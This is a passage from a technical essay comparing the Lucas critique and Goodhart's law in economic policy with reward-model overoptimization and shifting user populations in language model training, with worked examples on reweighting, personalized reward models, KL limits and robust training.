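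Suppose the prediction rises by *k* for each unit of a characteristic, and changing the characteristic by *a* units costs *ca*²/2. Applicants will raise it by *k*/*c*, which inflates the prediction by *k*²/*c*. If *k* = 2 and *c* = 4, everyone adds half a unit and the prediction is 1 too high. A statistician who anticipates this can make the predictions accurate again by subtracting 1 from each. But applicants still have to spend 0.5 each, because anyone who stayed honest would get a prediction 1 too low.

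If the cost of manipulation depends on the percentage change in the characteristic, the statistician has to reduce k instead of subtracting a constant, because people with higher true values make larger changes. With the same numbers, k falls from 2 to 1.46. Hennessy and Goodhart also find that shrinking the coefficients, which statisticians often do to avoid fitting noise, reduces manipulation. A statistician who cares only about accuracy will shrink them less than is best for society, because the applicants bear the cost of manipulation.

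Hennessy and Goodhart present their method as a way to put Lucas's advice into practice, since it works out how people will respond to a new rule before choosing the rule. But their model is also mathematically close to overoptimization. Suppose that the length of a language model's responses is normally distributed with standard deviation s. Raising the average length by a, with the same spread, produces a KL divergence of a²/(2s²). If the reward model adds k points per unit of length and β is the price of moving, training maximizes

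ka − βa²/(2s²).

This is the applicant's problem with c = β/s². The language model's training replaces the applicant, and the KL penalty replaces the cost of manipulation.

Composition doesn't matter in their main model, because the past and future groups follow the same statistical relationship and everyone faces the same cost function. It would matter if costs differed. Suppose half of the applicants have c = 4 and the other half c = 1. With k = 2, the first group inflates its predictions by 1 and the second by 4, an average of 2.5. A statistician could subtract 2.5 from every prediction and be right on average. But if the second group grew to 60% of applicants, the average inflation would be 2.8 and the corrected predictions would be 0.3 too high on average, although neither group had changed its behaviour.

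Majka and El-Mhamdi start from the optimization side. Their proxy is the goal plus an error, and they ask what happens to options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m as m rises. They distinguish four outcomes:

- *no Goodhart*: the proxy still helps to tell good options from better ones, and the goal approaches its maximum;
- *benign*: the proxy stops being informative among the selected options, but the goal still approaches its maximum;
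- *weak*: the goal stays below its maximum;
- *strong*: the goal falls to its minimum.

When the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options shrinks in proportion to 1/m, but the average value of the goal keeps rising. A weak correlation among the best-scoring responses is therefore not enough to show that optimization has started to do harm.

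Errors with heavy tails can produce the strong form. An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores when the error had a heavier tail than the goal. It assumed that the error was independent of the goal. But in Majka and El-Mhamdi's case, where the largest errors go with the worst responses, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, their approximation gives an average goal of about 0.01 for one tail and 0.001 for a lighter one.

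All of this concerns the fixed-population error. Majka and El-Mhamdi use one unchanging distribution of goals and errors, with no people who could join or leave. They mention Lucas only when describing an earlier version of Hennessy and Goodhart's work.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the most direct comparison between machine learning and economic forecasting, and list three differences. First, machine learning models may be unable to predict perfectly even when nobody reacts to them, so a stable model need not be the best one. Second, predictions can change people's characteristics as well as the outcomes being predicted. Third, a macroeconomic forecast is a single public statement about the whole economy, whereas a machine learning model makes separate predictions about individuals, whose reactions add up. An assistant resembles the machine learning case in this last respect, because experts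 and beginners each react to the answers they receive.

The equation for learning and steering has the same shape as the split used here, with steering in place of the composition loss. But steering covers every way a model can change its data, so it doesn't distinguish a beginner who leaves from one whose tastes change. The basic framework also has no memory, since deploying the same model always produces the same data. In the retention example, the experts' share keeps rising for many rounds under the same model policy, so the framework can describe where the population settles but not the changes along the way.

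Hardt and Mendler-Dünner bring the economists' worry about representative agents into machine learning, where many models of how people respond to a classifier assume that everyone responds in the same perfectly rational way. They cite Kirman's criticism of this assumption and a finding by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues that stable models can cease to exist if even a small fraction of people don't respond strategically. The mix of strategic and non-strategic people matters here, although it doesn't depend on the model.

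Another model in their survey divides the population into groups and writes the data as

D(θ) = Σ αᵢ N(mᵢ(θ), Σᵢ),

where αᵢ is the share of group i, N is a normal distribution, mᵢ(θ) is the group's average and Σᵢ describes its spread. The averages depend on the deployed model, but the shares are fixed. For the programmers and students, or the experts and beginners, it would have to be the other way round, with fixed averages and shares αᵢ(θ) that depend on the model. Hashimoto and colleagues' model of retention has this form.

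## Remedies from both fields

When each group's preferences stay fixed and only the groups' shares change, a developer who knows which group made each comparison can correct a pooled score by reweighting the groups' results, without collecting new comparisons. In the example of the experts and beginners, experts choose the technical answer, A, 73.1% of the time and beginners choose it 4.7% of the time. Reweighting these rates for an expert share of 60% gives a win rate of 45.8%, a pooled gap of −0.17 and an average gap of −0.6.

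These estimates don't require much data. With 1,000 old comparisons, 700 from experts and 300 from beginners, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the new win rate and 0.24 for the new average gap. The average gap is harder to estimate because beginners choose A only about 14 times in 300, which leaves their gap uncertain.

### One set of effects, new weights

Economists use the same idea for programmes that people can choose to join. Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, start from the fact that something like college benefits some people more than others, and that people decide whether to go partly by how much they expect to gain. Suppose that everyone stands in a line, from the keenest to join (u = 0) to the most reluctant (u = 1). The *marginal treatment effect* is the average effect on people at a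 given point in the line,

MTE(u) = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | U = u),

where Y₁ is a person's outcome, such as earnings, if they join and Y₀ is the outcome if they don't. When a government policy brings more people in, the average effect on the newcomers is

∫ MTE(u) ω(u) du,

where the weight ω(u) reflects how many of them come from each point in the line. Each government policy needs its own weights, but the MTE curve stays the same.

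For example, let MTE(u) = 0.4 − 0.4u, so the people keenest to participate gain the most. The average gain across the whole population is 0.20. A subsidy that raises participation from 50% to 60% brings in people between u = 0.5 and u = 0.6, who gain 0.18 on average. If a later subsidy raised participation from 80% to 90%, the new participants would gain only 0.06 on average.

*MTE as Generator* (Heckman 2022) gives a fuller numerical example from the same work. The average effect is 0.200 for the whole population and 0.235 for people who already take part, but only 0.155 for the people who respond to a 20% stronger incentive. A government that used the population average would overestimate the benefit to these newcomers by 29%. Instrumental variables, a standard method that uses outside variation in incentives to separate cause from effect, does no better here, with an estimate of 0.201.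 The same problem arose with Alcoa's health plans, where the average saving was a poor guide to the savings from employees who volunteered for a high deductible.

The curve stays fixed only for some government policies. Heckman and Vytlacil leave out effects on the wider economy, so their method would miss a fall in graduates' wages if a subsidy sent many more people to college. Their method also needs a comparison group of people who don't take part, and a change in incentives has to push similar people in the same direction. An assistant that starts giving technical answers attracts experts and repels beginners, so no single ranking of users by reluctance would describe both groups. The developer would have to estimate a separate curve for each.

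### Scores for each prompt and each user

Developers can distinguish between prompts as well as between people. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), a method for ranking language models from people's votes, gives every model a separate Bradley-Terry score for each prompt. Developers can combine these scores over a new mix of prompts to produce a new ranking without new votes. This corrects for a change in what people ask, but it corrects for a change in who is asking only if the wording of the prompt reveals who they are.

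Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead give each user h a personal score,

r(x, y; h) = w₁(h) f₁(x, y) + … + w_d(h) f_d(x, y).

The functions f are features of a response that the developer learns from everyone's comparisons. One might track technical detail and another length. The weights w describe how much a particular person cares about each feature. For a new user, the developer keeps the features and estimates only the weights, which may take just a few comparisons. The training data must record which comparisons came from the same rater, but it need not identify the rater.

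Personal scores can do more than correct a forecast, because the assistant can use them to give different people different answers. With 70% experts, an assistant that always gives A provides the preferred answer 52.6% of the time. One that gives A to experts and the plain answer, B, to beginners does so

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.953 = 0.798

of the time, and the figure rises to 0.820 if experts fall to 60% of users. What each person receives no longer depends on how many others want the same thing, so a change in composition does much less harm.

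Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the reliability of such a model depends on the number of raters, m, and the number of comparisons per rater, n. For a reward model chosen in advance, the gap between its average error on the training data and on the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(v/n + V))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Here v is how much the error varies between one rater's comparisons, and V is how much the average error varies between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only v's contribution to the bound. With v = 0.04, V = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.043 if 100 raters make 100 comparisons each. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.042. If 10,000 raters make one comparison each, the bound is 0.006.

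A developer who followed this calculation to its limit would collect only one comparison from each rater. The identifiers would then carry no information, and the data would be as anonymous as before.

### Finding groups that nobody labelled

Asking each person to judge the same pair twice can reveal disagreement that a single comparison can't. With one comparison each, a mix of 70% experts and 30% beginners looks just like a population where everyone has a gap of +0.10. If each person judges the pair twice, with independent random variation in their choices, the share who choose A both times is 0.7 × 0.731² + 0.3 × 0.047² = 37% in the mixed population, compared with 0.526² = 28% in the uniform one.

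Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct direct preference optimization, though only approximately. With a label from every type of user on every comparison, they can recover the average preference exactly, using only the comparisons on which all types agree. The example shows why this works. The odds that an expert and a beginner both choose A, rather than both choosing B, are

e¹ × e⁻³ = e⁻².

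Half the exponent is −1, the average of the two gaps when both groups count equally. But an expert and a beginner agree only 29% of the time, so the method discards 71% of the data. Shirali and colleagues proved that no direct method of this kind can use the rest and still guarantee the right answer. Separate reward models can use all the data, but they require more training and storage.

If nobody knows the types in advance, a developer can estimate them along with the scores. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide users into a fixed number of groups and give each group its own reward model. They assign every user to the group whose model best fits that user's labels, refit the models, and repeat. To keep small groups stable, they also give users from the other groups a little weight in each model. In simulated robot tasks with sparse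 and noisy feedback, this method served users better than either a single shared model or a separate model for each person.

A few labels can be enough to tell groups apart when their tastes differ sharply. In the example, someone who chooses B once has a 60% chance of being a beginner, and after three independent choices of B the chance is 95%. Groups with similar tastes would take many more labels to distinguish, and real users may not fall into groups at all.

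Personalized reward models can also fail the people they are supposed to help. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on users with common and uncommon preferences. On one benchmark, two existing methods correctly predicted 77% to 78% of the majority's choices but only 31% to 34% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Another existing method reached 70% for the minority. Zhao and colleagues trained a specialist model for each group and then trained one model to imitate all the specialists, which raised the minority figure to 74% with hardly any change for the majority. These errors matter for reweighting because a growing minority makes the corrected average depend more on the scores the developer knows least well.

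A reward model that scores behaviour accurately may still not produce good behaviour. In Kim and Choi's *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), simulated robots learned from an individual reward model for each scripted user, and some of these models were much harder to optimize against than others. Training on the easier users' rewards first, then continuing from the resulting policies, raised average satisfaction to between 1.2 and 2.1 times that of the best alternative.

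All of these methods assume that the groups' preferences don't change. If beginners get used to technical answers, reweighting their old choices will give the wrong result even if the developer knows exactly how many beginners remain. Economists face a similar limit. In the tax simulations, weighting workers by productivity made the fitted elasticity more stable but didn't make it constant.

### Staying close to the starting policy

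A more cautious approach is to avoid changes large enough to invalidate the fitted model. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) studied how far a central bank can depart from its usual behaviour before people conclude that its rule has changed. In their model economy, the money supply grows slowly under one regime, which lasts 30 years on average, and quickly under another, which lasts ten. People can see money growth but not the regime, so they infer the regime from recent growth. An unusual decision affects the economy directly, and it has a further effect if it changes what people believe about the regime. Lucas warned about this second effect.

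Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effect is within the normal range. Let e₁, …, e_K be the central bank's departures from its usual rule over K months, measured in standard deviations, and let C_s be the effect of a one-unit departure after s months. Their statistic is

(C₀e_K + C₁e_(K−1) + … + C_(K−1)e₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_(K−1)²).

A value near or above 2, in either direction, is a warning. Suppose each departure has a lasting effect of 1 and K is 16. A single departure of three standard deviations scores only 3/4 = 0.75, but a departure of one standard deviation every month scores 16/4 = 4. This is consistent with Leeper and Zha's finding that small, persistent interventions are more likely to make a forecasting model unreliable than large, brief ones.

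Many of the options that the Federal Reserve routinely considers passed this test, and some would still have changed the economic outlook enough to matter. *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models* (Harrison, 2014) applies the same standard to central banks' announcements about future interest rates and shows how to keep simulated announcements within it. A high score doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong, because the two regimes may be so alike that people's beliefs about them hardly matter. A low score makes a change in beliefs less of a concern, but the statistic doesn't measure changes in who works or what they own, which caused the problems in the tax simulations.

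In AI training, the KL penalty plays a similar role by keeping the language model where the reward model's training data are most relevant. But the KL divergence measures how much the responses themselves change, averaged over prompts. The modesty statistic measures how unusual a new government policy's effects would look to people who have lived with the old one, and neither measure directly captures who will leave.

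The average KL divergence can be small even when the assistant's behavior changes a lot for a few people. Suppose beginners' technical questions make up 1% of all prompts, and the assistant goes from giving answer A half the time to giving it every time. The KL divergence on those prompts is ln 2 = 0.69, but averaged over all prompts it is 0.007. Every beginner who asks a technical question now gets the answer most beginners dislike, and many may leave.

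Small changes also accumulate over repeated use. If an infuriating kind of response goes from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the KL divergence per response is about 0.014. For someone who receives 100 responses a month, the chance of seeing at least one such response in a month rises from 10% to 63%. If a single one drives a beginner away, most beginners who use the assistant this much will leave within a month. The divergence over all 100 responses is 1.4, so a limit that looks strict for one response can be loose for a regular user. Leeper and Zha's result about small, persistent interventions follows the same logic.

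The mix of users can change even when the KL divergence between successive models is zero. In the retention example, the experts' share keeps rising although the assistant gives the same answers in every round. A closer equivalent of the modesty test would compare each group's rate of leaving, or its share of requests, with normal month-to-month variation, which requires recording each user's group.

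Staying close to the starting model also preserves any flaws it already has, such as serving beginners badly. Measuring each new model's distance from the previous version rather than the original avoids this, but many small steps can then move the model arbitrarily far from the original.

### Refitting after each change

If the model does have to move far, a developer can stop along the way to collect fresh comparisons and fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Recall that the gain in gold score is d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that the model covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), so the total is

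R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Refitting therefore adds bd log k to the gain. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, as in the earlier example, optimizing against a single reward model to a KL divergence of 100 (d = 10) gives a gain of 0.39. Two rounds give 1.78 and four give 3.17.

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption. They expected the formula to fail when each round becomes very short, and it does become implausible as the number of rounds grows. It implies that k rounds multiply the highest attainable gain by k, so a developer could improve the model without limit just by refitting more often. Refitting also doesn't fix errors that affect a, such as random noise in the proxy.

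Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, and progress levelled off after three rounds. This levelling off isn't strong evidence against Gao and colleagues' formula, since at a fixed distance its log k term also grows more slowly with each round. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how much the model could improve. Runs that continued from an overoptimized model often failed to recover.

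The simulated judge in these experiments never left, but real users can leave, and a refit can use only the judgements of those who remain. After ten rounds of the retention example, 419 of the 700 original experts remain, but only 32 of the 300 beginners. A developer who knows which group each user belongs to can restore the original shares by giving each remaining beginner's judgements a weight of 9.3 and each remaining expert's a weight of 1.67.

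But the people who stay may differ from those who left in ways that the developer hasn't recorded. Suppose that half the beginners have a gap of −5 and a 65% chance of staying each round, while the other half have a gap of −1 and a 95% chance. Together they start with the same average gap of −3 and the same 80% retention as before. After ten rounds, about two people from the first half and 90 from the second remain, with an average gap of −1.09. Weighting these 92 people up to 300 would give an estimated average of +0.37 for the whole original population, when the true average is −0.20. Collecting more comparisons from current users would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

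Keeping the old comparisons helps, because they include the judgements of people who later left. But these people never saw the newest model's responses, so the developer has to find some of them and ask them to judge those responses. Governments can sometimes avoid this problem, because a household that stops working still appears in surveys and tax records. But refitting takes governments a long time. In the tax simulations, even 50 years of data were not enough to estimate the fitted elasticity accurately.

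### Allowing for the shift

Economists can also widen their forecast intervals to allow for the possibility that the parameters may move. Chang and colleagues tried this for two of their reforms. They let the fitted household's patience, elasticity and willingness to work, and the level of technology, each shift at random when government policy changed. A typical shift was as large as the parameter's ordinary estimation error, with a standard deviation of 0.09 for the elasticity. The table gives the true effects in percent and the 90% intervals before and after this allowance.

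| Reform and outcome | True effect | Original interval | Interval with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tax cut: output | 3.44 | 2.96 to 3.15 | 1.51 to 4.47 |
| Labour tax cut: consumption | 7.33 | 7.84 to 8.03 | 6.53 to 8.78 |
| Labour tax cut: employment | 6.06 | 2.96 to 3.15 | 2.26 to 3.78 |
| Labour tax cut: welfare | 4.51 | 6.60 to 6.68 | 5.70 to 7.58 |
| More transfers: output | −2.19 | −3.22 to −3.04 | −4.70 to −1.56 |
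| More transfers: consumption | 3.04 | 1.79 to 1.98 | 0.67 to 3.10 |
| More transfers: employment | −5.45 | −3.22 to −3.04 | −4.12 to −2.32 |
| More transfers: welfare | 5.80 | 3.10 to 3.18 | 2.18 to 4.11 |

The wider intervals contain the true effects on output and consumption for both reforms, although the effect of more transfers on consumption is barely inside. They still exclude the true effects on employment and welfare. The allowance was too small, since the fitted elasticity fell by 0.70 after the tax cut and rose by 1.44 with more transfers, about 8 and 16 times the assumed standard deviation.

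The allowance also would not have changed the government's decision. The two welfare intervals don't overlap, so the government would still confidently choose the tax cut over more transfers, although more transfers are better. Wider intervals reflect a forecast's uncertainty more accurately, but they barely move its centre, so the ranking of the options changes little.

Setting a better allowance requires evidence of how far parameters have moved in the past. Chang and colleagues suggest models whose parameters vary over time or switch between regimes, but don't offer a working procedure. Fernandez-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramirez estimated such a model, in which people know that the parameters drift and plan accordingly. These estimates could replace an arbitrary standard deviation, as long as the next government policy is no more disruptive than earlier ones.

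For reward models, one form of allowance is to act on a cautious estimate of the score. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, consider an assistant that learns from college students and then has to answer preschool children. Their reward model takes in facts about the user, such as age and education, and scores a response as

r = xᵀΘφ,

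where x lists the user's characteristics, φ lists the features of the prompt and response, and the matrix Θ describes how the two interact. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 features, Θ has 81,920 entries. Lee and colleagues assume that a few underlying patterns explain most of them. Three patterns would take only about 12,300 numbers, so the model can learn from less data.

The assistant then gives each response a pessimistic score, near the bottom of the range that the data allow, and chooses the response with the highest score. In simulations, and on a benchmark where different reward models stand in for different users, this came closer to the best possible choices than existing methods did. But the pessimistic score accounts only for uncertainty about Θ, as the original intervals in the tax simulations did. If the data contain no children, the model relies on the assumption that the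 pattern found among adults continues down to age four.

*Distributionally robust* training allows for a change in the population. The developer specifies a range of possible populations and fits the reward model to minimize its prediction error on the population it predicts worst. If experts might make up anywhere from 70% to 80% of users, the pooled gap could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.38, and robust training gives the most cautious value, 0.10. If the range is 60% to 80%, A could win or lose a majority of comparisons, and robust training gives a gap of zero, because any other value would make the model's predictions worse than a coin toss for one of the possible populations.

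When the gap is zero, optimization does not push the assistant to give A more or less often. Suppose the starting model gives A half the time. If experts are 60% of users, leaving the model alone limits the average loss to 0.30, compared with 0.60 for always giving A. If experts are 80% of users, leaving it alone yields an average gain of 0.10, compared with 0.20 for always giving A. The developer gives up 0.10 in the second case to avoid losing an extra 0.30 in the first.

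In Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete simulation, robust training kept more African-American English users without information about who belonged to which group. But robust training also gives extra weight to comparisons the model predicts badly, some of which may be judges' mistakes. Directly giving minority groups more weight can also hurt the majority. On one of Zhao and colleagues' two benchmarks, a reweighting method had the second-highest minority accuracy of seven methods, at 73%, but the lowest majority accuracy, at 76%. On the other benchmark, it was among the best for both groups.

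Protecting the worst-off group's utility is harder than protecting the accuracy of predictions for that group, because comparisons reveal only differences in utility between options. If, for example, experts value A at 1 more than B and beginners value it at 3 less, the choice that is best for the worst-off group depends on values the comparisons don't reveal. If B is worth 0 to everyone, then A is worth 1 to experts and −3 to beginners, and a developer protecting the worst-off group chooses B. If A is worth 0 to everyone, then B is worth −1 to experts and 3 to beginners, and the same developer chooses A. Shirali and colleagues therefore reject worst-case rules of this kind in favour of weighted averages.

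Someone also has to choose the range of populations. An allowance of ten percentage points a year would have been too small for the shift towards non-work messages on ChatGPT. But a wider range leaves the ranking of more pairs of responses uncertain, and the robust score gives no basis for choosing between the responses in those pairs.
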